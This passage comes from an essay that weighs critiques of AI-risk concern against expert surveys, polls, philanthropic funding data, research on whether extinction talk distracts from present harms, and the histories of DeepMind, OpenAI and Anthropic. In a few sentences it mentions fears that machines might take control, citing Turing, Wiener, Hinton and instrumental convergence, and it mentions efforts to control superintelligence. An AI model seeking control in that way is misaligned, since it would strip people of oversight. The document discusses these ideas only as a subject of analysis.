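| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. But he had asked them only when they expected it, not whether they thought it would be dangerous. A researcher who expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have counted as unworried. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this objection within weeks. The poll is still decent evidence that eminent researchers thought the technology was distant, which Cegłowski and Floridi were also saying.

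Katja Grace and colleagues had asked about danger that same year. They surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and later repeated the survey with people who published in later years. The main milestone was a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of such a machine, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

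| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even odds of the milestone by | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

A typical machine learning researcher in 2016 was neither alarmed nor dismissive. The 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues, asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

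One good reason to distrust these numbers is that researchers gave very different answers to similar questions. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. Given that 69-year gap, they had probably not thought much about the question, and the 5% may mean little more than "unlikely but possible".

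The other problem is that most researchers didn't reply, and those who were worried may have been keener to answer. Grace's team reduced it by revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Even if every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey considered the danger negligible, about 6% to 8% of everyone invited would still have put it at 10% or more. That would be a minority, but far too many people to come only from the AI risk community, which had about 300 technical researchers in 2022. Grace belongs to that community, so it would be useful for a sceptic to run the same survey.

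In a smaller survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts in 2024 and 2025 about AI risk, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea at the centre of the community's case, and the least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. In a 2025 report from the AAAI, the association Etzioni had polled, about 70% of respondents opposed a halt to research toward human-level AI that would last until researchers found a way to control it fully. Many experts now share some of the concern but do not support such a halt.

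Few experts who had something to lose had spoken up by 2015. That changed in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The same month, he and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Hinton was 75 and could afford to resign, but both men were casting doubt on the value of their own life's work. Neither was a complete outsider to the AI risk community, since Bengio had advised OpenAI in 2015 and MIRI had named Hinton among its sympathisers in 2017. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, still thinks such fears are misguided. Even so, financial self-interest and a love of computer science do not explain well why two of the most celebrated AI researchers would warn people about AI.

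### Voters, governments and the Vatican

The public is more worried than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited. In a March 2026 NBC News poll of registered voters, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

Most of this worry is about things other than superintelligence, such as jobs, schools, scams and electricity bills. When YouGov asked Americans in the summer of 2025 specifically about the possibility that AI might end the human race, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Such answers are easy to give, and the people who give them seldom change how they live or vote because of this fear. But it is clearly not confined to affluent technologists.

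Crawford's explanation implies that women should worry less than men about powerful AI, or at least no more. Pew found that women are more pessimistic than men about AI in general, and that the gap is larger among experts. Of the AI experts it surveyed, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Crawford could answer that the women had bias and surveillance in mind. To test her claim properly, a pollster would have to ask about losing control of AI and break down the answers by sex, race and income.

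International comparisons give her some support. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea and 19% in India were. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, since South Korea is rich and Brazilians were nearly as worried as Americans.

Governments took up the subject quickly in 2023. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance complained about "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. If officials had independently become convinced that AI was a mortal danger, they would probably not have lost interest so fast.

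The Vatican's document on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), mentions the fear that AI weapons could pose an "existential risk" to humanity. It attributes this fear to AI researchers, so the Vatican did not arrive at it independently. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the Vatican on AI, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Other signatories included Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. These people share no obvious class interest. But the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, organised the statement and collected the signatures.

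### Persuaded or convinced independently

The AI risk community worked hard to spread its views through books, fellowships, open letters and paid positions in policy. Ahmed and colleagues argue that its members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that they will continue to shape the debate.

Experts who merely repeat the community's view add little evidence, so a large group of worried experts is much stronger evidence if its members reached their views independently. Suppose a reader gives the danger a 10% probability, then learns that ten experts are worried, each of whom was 1.2 times as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the ten reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 6.2, and the probability rises to 41%. If nine of them repeated the first, it rises only to about 12%.

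Agreement can still be evidence when it comes from persuasion, however. Nearly all biologists learned about evolution from someone else, but their agreement counts because they could have found a flaw and had good reason to publish it. Similarly, an expert who tries and fails to refute an argument adds some evidence for it, much more than a celebrity who signs a letter.

The clearest cases of independent concern predate the community. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, who was still warning in 1960 that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". But both were male mathematicians at elite universities, so they are poor evidence against Crawford's point about who tends to hold this fear.

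The median estimate of the danger in Grace's surveys stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023, though it should have risen as the community grew if outreach were driving researchers' opinions. The expected date of the milestone shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out in between. That shift looks more like a response to the technology than to a campaign. The growing support for safety research could have either cause.

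The signs of persuasion are stronger within effective altruism. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises answers from about 1,850 people in the 2024 survey. How involved someone is predicts concern about AI far better than demographic characteristics do. The obvious explanation is that people absorb the view as they spend more time with others who hold it. But people who already worry about AI may also become more involved, or those who don't may drift away. Only a study that follows the same people from before they join could separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the result counts against Crawford's explanation, since sex and race should matter more if a sheltered life is the cause of the concern.

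An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the community's arguments are not especially persuasive. In 2023 the institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to study and debate the risk for about eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. If eight weeks of the best available arguments moved sceptics so little, ordinary outreach probably can't explain most of the change among experts. But the experiment ended before the most impressive AI systems appeared, and the same arguments may be more persuasive to someone who has just watched an AI system do their job.

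Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book on AI risk years before he took the danger seriously, and changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. Hinton has said that his own research on computers that work more like brains convinced him that digital models had an advantage, because thousands of copies can each learn something different and then share it. He reached that conclusion without the AI risk community's help. But when he explains why such machines might try to take control, he uses instrumental convergence, an argument Bostrom and MIRI had made for years.

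## Where the money and attention went

Concern about AI spread well beyond the people who first felt it and attracted a lot of money. In 2015, Matthews feared this would leave less money for the poor. He also suspected believers in AI risk were looking after their own interests. Crawford thought they were drawing attention away from people software was already harming. We can check these charges against budgets, salaries and laws.

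### Malaria nets and machines

Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015 was about twice what Alexander thought the whole world spent on AI risk in a year. By July the Future of Life Institute had granted about $7 million to 37 research projects, with some help from Open Philanthropy. Musk would probably not have spent the money on malaria nets otherwise, so his gift is little evidence for or against Matthews's fear. A donor who funds both causes would be a better test.

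That donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funds AI safety and the charities GiveWell recommends, which mostly work on health in poor countries.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety | Its funding for GiveWell's recommendations | GiveWell's grants from all donors |
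|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | about $70 million | $110 million |
| 2021 | no comparable figure | $300 million | over $500 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $87 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | about $100 million | $418 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | $1 billion (committed) | about $1 billion (expected) |

The AI figures from 2024 on come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical research, security and the training of new people. GiveWell's totals for the same years come from its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and its 2021 total from *Historical EA funding data* (2022). The AI column is approximate. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving, presumably because it defines AI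 safety more narrowly.

For a few years Matthews's fear looked reasonable. Open Philanthropy set aside $350 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, but in October 2023 it committed only $300 million in total for the next three years. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) says it had become more selective about global health grants because its assets had fallen, it had found more cost-effective projects, and there were "shifting allocations in our portfolio". The last reason is vague, but it may well include a shift toward AI, in which case the poor did lose some funding to AI.

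At first, the money that global health lost doesn't seem to have gone to AI. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) calculated that recorded grants for long-term risks fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, and those for global health by 9%. The post had originally described an overall decline in funding and a squeeze on global health to pay for AI. After readers supplied fuller figures, its author dropped the claim of an overall decline and concluded that GiveWell was holding steady.

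Funding for global health then jumped. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced nearly as much for one year as the funder had committed over the previous decade. Its largest grant ever is $212 million for malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to which GiveWell added $64 million. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation called Resolution.

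### A smaller share of a larger sum

In 2015, AI safety received less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations combined. In 2026 it is due to receive about half. The share for GiveWell's recommendations has fallen, but the amount is about 14 times what it was in 2015.

The wider movement shows the same pattern, but less strongly. *Historical EA funding data* recorded $2.6 billion in grants from 2012 to 2022, about 63% of which went to global health. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, puts global health's share at roughly 50% for 2025, with another 30% for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Coefficient Giving accounts for the shift, since about half its money went to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health. Among the other funders, global health's share rose from about 60% to 70%.

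A defender of Matthews could say that the poor should have received the AI money too. Coefficient Giving now funds health projects if they save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. At that price, the $1 billion it expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 would save ten million years of healthy life. The real number would be lower because the best projects would run out, but anyone who thinks the AI work is useless should still find the loss appalling.

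But the money might not have gone to health otherwise, and the belief in AI, which Matthews thought would crowd out poverty as a cause, also pushes some money toward the poor. The funder's main reason for the 2026 surge is that it expects donors to have much more to give in the coming years. Its second reason is that powerful AI, if all goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need less charity later, so it makes sense to give sooner.

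Wealth from AI shares is a risky source of funding for malaria nets. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that the expected wealth depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and could be low or zero. The 2026 commitment is also a one-off. A charity that relies on it to hire staff could be in financial trouble if AI shares crash.

Governments have taken far more money from the poor by cutting aid than AI safety has. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a Seattle research centre, estimated that international health aid fell by about $10 billion in 2025, roughly thirty times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety that year. Musk played a part in the cuts. While working for the Trump administration, he boasted of feeding the US aid agency "into the wood chipper", but he did not do it to pay for AI research.

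The claim that AI would take money from the poor has failed on the figures to December 2026, although the 2023 cut counts in its favour. Matthews's milder prediction, that effective altruism would become increasingly about AI, has held up.

### What safety costs and what AI costs

The field open to the computer science majors Matthews described did grow much larger. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites funding estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven private funders, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because the funders give to each other.

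This is still tiny next to the cost of building AI. Matthews puts 2026 investment in AI infrastructure at $650–700 billion, so companies are spending roughly $370 on chips and data centres for every dollar these funders give to safety. The comparison leaves out governments and the companies' own safety teams, whose budgets are rarely published. Britain started with £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and the US Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million the next year. Even if total safety spending were three times what these funders give, companies would still be spending more than a hundred times as much on infrastructure.

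Spending on AI development far exceeded spending on AI safety from the start. DeepMind alone spent about £200 million on its staff in 2017, nearly 30 times the estimated worldwide spending on AI safety that year. OpenAI's founding donors promised $1 billion, but it eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from others. It raised far more once it could take money from investors.

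Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants through his Future Fund in February 2022. Commenters under *Historical EA funding data* counted $97 million in grants for long-term causes by that summer, including $20 million for 76 AI projects. One person received $50,000 for six months of safety research. In November FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned, and researchers who had planned around its money had to look for other funding. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for using his customers' deposits.

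FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, 25 times as much as the fund's AI grants. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion to help repay customers. A donor who said he feared AI had therefore put far more money into a company that builds it than into charities that study its dangers, though Anthropic would say that it also studies them.

### Who got rich

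Warning about the dangers of AI paid modestly in the early years. According to MIRI's tax filings from around 2010, Yudkowsky's salary was roughly $100,000 a year, which was comfortable but less than a senior programmer could earn at Google.

OpenAI was a non-profit too, but it competed with Google for the same people. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million and Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, more than $800,000. When the New York Times reported these salaries in 2018, Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times as large. A man paid $1.9 million isn't making much of a sacrifice, but Sutskever earned that salary through his skill in machine learning, and he could have had it, or more, without worrying about AI risk.

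The fortunes came later, from company shares. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger complains that some people he wants to hire could earn millions a year doing safety work at AI companies, and think they would do about as much good there. Coefficient Giving can't match that pay, but it is considering raising its own and has encouraged the groups it funds to pay more. A career in AI safety is no longer a financial sacrifice for many people, even outside the companies.

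Anthropic's seven founders have done best, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In February 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion. If each founder owned about 1.8% of it, as press estimates at the time implied, their shares were together worth about $48 billion and the pledge about $38 billion. Every $100 billion change in the company's valuation changes the pledge by about $10 billion.

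The founders' pledge would be one of the largest charitable gifts ever made, and it doesn't look like the plan of people motivated by money. But it is a promise about shares, and nobody knows yet how much of it they will fulfill. Each founder would still keep well over $1 billion at that valuation. Giving away a fortune also brings influence, because the giver chooses the causes. The pledge is therefore better evidence against greed than against a wish for power.

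The donors and the builders have been close for a long time. When Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed, to its credit, that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. These ties are a clear example of the closed circle that critics complained about.

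Much of the money for safety now depends on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. The funders that these investors back or run account for nearly four-fifths of the $1.8 billion in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Some of them still pay for research that embarrasses the companies, but a group that wanted to shut the industry down would be asking for money from people whose wealth depends on it.

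Self-interest now works in the opposite direction to what Matthews suspected. An employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to think that building AI is safe enough, or at least that her own employer should be the one to do it. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI eventually let him keep them. Not everyone who worries about AI is as brave, but his worry clearly wasn't in his financial interest.

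Anyone who predicted that concern about AI risk would pay has been proved right, since several early believers became very rich. But financial self-interest does not explain why people worried in 2015, when the worry itself paid little.

### Advisers and elections

Money can also buy access to policymakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these advisers steered lawmakers' attention toward catastrophic risks and away from bias and privacy. Horizon replied that it doesn't tell its fellows what to work on. Two months later Politico found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a separate group of AI advisers in Congress.

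Opponents of AI regulation have more to spend on elections than its supporters. Leading the Future, which opposes what it sees as a patchwork of strict state laws, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards and hoped to raise a total of $50–75 million.

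David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of scaring people to get rules that would suit it. That is possible, since a rich company can afford paperwork that would bankrupt a start-up. But most of the industry's election money is on the side opposing Anthropic, which is not what we would expect if fear of AI were simply good for business.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes how little the safety side had won by then. The US Senate's 2023 forums on AI led to no significant law in 2024. California's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to assess risks before releasing a model, but the governor vetoed it. Open Philanthropy also noticed a louder and better organised lobby against such rules. California later passed a narrower safety law in 2025.

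### Three complaints about distraction

Critics have said for a decade that fear of future AI distracts from present harms, but they have meant different things. Crawford's complaint in the New York Times was mainly about money and conferences. Lawrence was more concerned with public debate. He wrote in *Future of AI 5* that talk of the singularity was "deflecting us from the humdrum of the actual decisions we need to make", above all about who controls personal data. He thought the present danger was that mundane algorithms would gradually restrict people's freedom. Floridi made the broadest complaint, calling the fear a preoccupation of rich, leisured societies that had forgotten the real evils.

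The argument returned when governments took up AI risk in 2023. That June, Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article from the following week in which critics said doomsday claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse images, terrorist content and disinformation.

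To show that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, a critic has to show that the talk had some effect and that this effect drew attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weaknesses in both steps. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction rose together, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Technology executives who talk about the far future while resisting regulation could distract lawmakers, but companies also worry publicly about immediate harms because those hurt their brands.

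### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

The best experiments on distraction concern ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each worked like this:

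1. The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The fourth read nothing.
2. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that only their content would differ.
3. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was in the next ten years and how much it would matter.

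Readers of the doomsday headlines became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen.

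One result in the second study pointed the other way. Readers of the doomsday headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction, and the larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction. With 69 predictions registered across the three studies, a few stray results are to be expected, so this one justifies little more than another experiment. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

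Other research suggests that the critics may have overestimated how much public attention warnings of existential risk attract. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

### Why readers can't settle it

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could raise all their ratings at once, because a reader can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. A funder with $10 million has to divide it among the dangers, and a committee with ten days for hearings has to divide its time. The headlines in the experiment also didn't displace other stories, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about biased software. Readers would then never see the second story, and a questionnaire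 about the first wouldn't measure that loss.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

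With institutions, we again need to distinguish shares from totals. Suppose a parliament spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on present harms. After a wave of alarm about extinction, it spends 30 hours, 15 on present harms. The share spent on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the time has nearly doubled. Critics can point to the falling share and defenders to the added hours, but the critics have a real grievance only if present harms would have received more than 15 hours without the talk of extinction.

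Funding for research on present harms has grown. In January 2017, seven months after Crawford's essay, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. That was three times the estimated funding for AI safety in 2017, although the fund was to last several years. Crawford co-founded the AI Now Institute the same year to study the social effects of AI. In November 2023 ten American foundations committed more than $200 million to AI that serves the public, and in 2025 a similar group promised $500 million over five years. AI safety has since come to receive more money than research on present harms, but the latter still has many times the funding it had in 2016.

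In December 2023, after a year of headlines about extinction, Erich Grunewald, a writer sympathetic to the AI risk community, checked whether that attention had distracted from AI's present harms. He looked at new policies, internet searches, fundraising and the social media followings of people who work on those harms, and found no sign that any of these had suffered. His measures were rough and covered a short period, and they don't show what would have happened with fewer headlines about extinction.

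Laws have also mostly addressed existing uses of AI and their harms. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 to regulate existing uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added rules for the most powerful models after ChatGPT appeared, and kept the rest. When the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk uses, it cited missing technical standards and the burden on business, not a greater danger from superintelligence. In the United States, Congress made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI by the end of that year.

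The critics' best example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was created amid the alarm about AI in 2023 and at first studied AI's effects on society as well as its more extreme dangers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials were probably thinking more about security and relations with Washington than about superintelligence. Still, the institute had a limited budget, and it kept studying the dramatic risks while dropping the ones Crawford had written about.

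The distraction claim has therefore failed for readers and research money, since concern about present harms and funding for work on them held steady or grew. The evidence on lawmakers is mixed, because the British case fits the claim but most of the legislation doesn't. Counting the hours that parliaments and regulators spent on each kind of risk before and after 2023 would be a much better test than another survey, but nobody has done it yet.

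## What believers did when they ran the laboratories

In October 2016 Cegłowski said that people who expect a machine to take over the world use that expectation to justify taking over first. Chiang's 2017 essay implies something more ordinary, that technologists who feared a ruthless machine would build AI as ruthlessly as they had built their other companies. People who voiced the fear early have since founded or led DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so we can compare both predictions with what they did.

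### A Manhattan Project for AI

DeepMind was the first of these laboratories, founded in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, also gave money to the institute and had met the founders through one of the institute's events. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", but he also worried that companies and governments might start an arms race if they panicked about it in secret. TIME reports that he used to tell job applicants about the dangers to see how they would react.

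Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and agreed as part of the deal to set up a safety and ethics board, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Google never published the board's membership, and in 2021 DeepMind's leaders gave up a long attempt to win more independence. DeepMind only partly fits Cegłowski's prediction, since founders who wanted control above all would hardly have sold. It is a better example of Chiang's point, because the safeguard depended on a company that had little reason to enforce it.

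OpenAI's founders left a fuller record of their thinking, because many of their emails became public after Musk sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI".

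A month later Altman sent a plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

This is very close to the reasoning that Cegłowski described the following year, when the emails were still private. He was right on the central point, that believers would want to build the machine before anyone else and decide what it did. But the plan also included restraints that a simple grab for power would not need. Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built. He also promised to support all regulation "aggressively", but suggested holding back a public letter on regulation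 until the laboratory was under way.

Fear of DeepMind recurs in the early emails. Musk told the others to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind's founders had started out with much the same fear of AI as Musk.

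The founders were also less committed to openness than their publicity suggested. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving AI away could make the world more dangerous. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing it was the right strategy for now, if only to attract recruits. Musk replied, "Yup". Sutskever's answer to the warning was fair, since a dangerous technology may be a bad thing to give away. But it also meant that people joined and admired OpenAI partly for a policy its leaders expected to drop.

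### Who would be in charge

By 2017 the founders had concluded that a charity could not raise enough money for the computers they needed. Musk wanted a for-profit company with himself as chief executive, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*. That September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman. They reminded Musk that he feared an AI dictatorship under the head of DeepMind, and objected that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AI was connected to his political goals.

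Cegłowski suspected Altman of seeking power, but only from a distance. Sutskever and Brockman, who knew him well, had the same suspicion. Private emails like these are better evidence of motive than speeches, although lawyers and publicists on each side chose which ones to release.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Fortune (2024) quotes an email in which he told the others, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month. He may still have believed everything the letter said.

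Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that Altman "stole a charity", according to Semafor. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit sour grapes. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and transfer up to $150 billion to the non-profit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided after about two hours that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its original purpose.

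### Five days in November

OpenAI's founders did try to protect its mission from financial pressure. They promised in their 2018 charter that if another careful, well-meaning project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019 they created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The non-profit's board had no duty to the investors and could dismiss the chief executive.

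On 17 November 2023 the board used that power and fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and a third was Sutskever. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of these employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

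A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about the safety of a product. The firing still showed the limits of the board as a safeguard. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but they could not make the decision last against opposition from employees and investors. Believers had designed the board's power as a check on themselves, and other believers, who had shares to sell, helped to defeat it.

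OpenAI also backed away from other promises, with less publicity. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work out how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring its for-profit part as a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The company was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

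OpenAI has shown no sign of acting on its promise to help a careful rival. As Cegłowski had joked, nobody wanted to be Robin. Each group that started a new lab thought it would be more careful than the others, but it also added a competitor. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust DeepMind. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over its direction and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI because he distrusted all of them, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

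### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best test of both predictions, because its founders made caution its reason for existing. Its first important decision contradicted Chiang's prediction. By the summer of 2022 it had trained an early version of Claude but held it back, partly for more testing and partly because its leaders feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won hundreds of millions of users. The delay did not prevent the race, and it probably put Anthropic at a large commercial disadvantage.

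In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, and the difference by 2026 was that a pause would be expensive.

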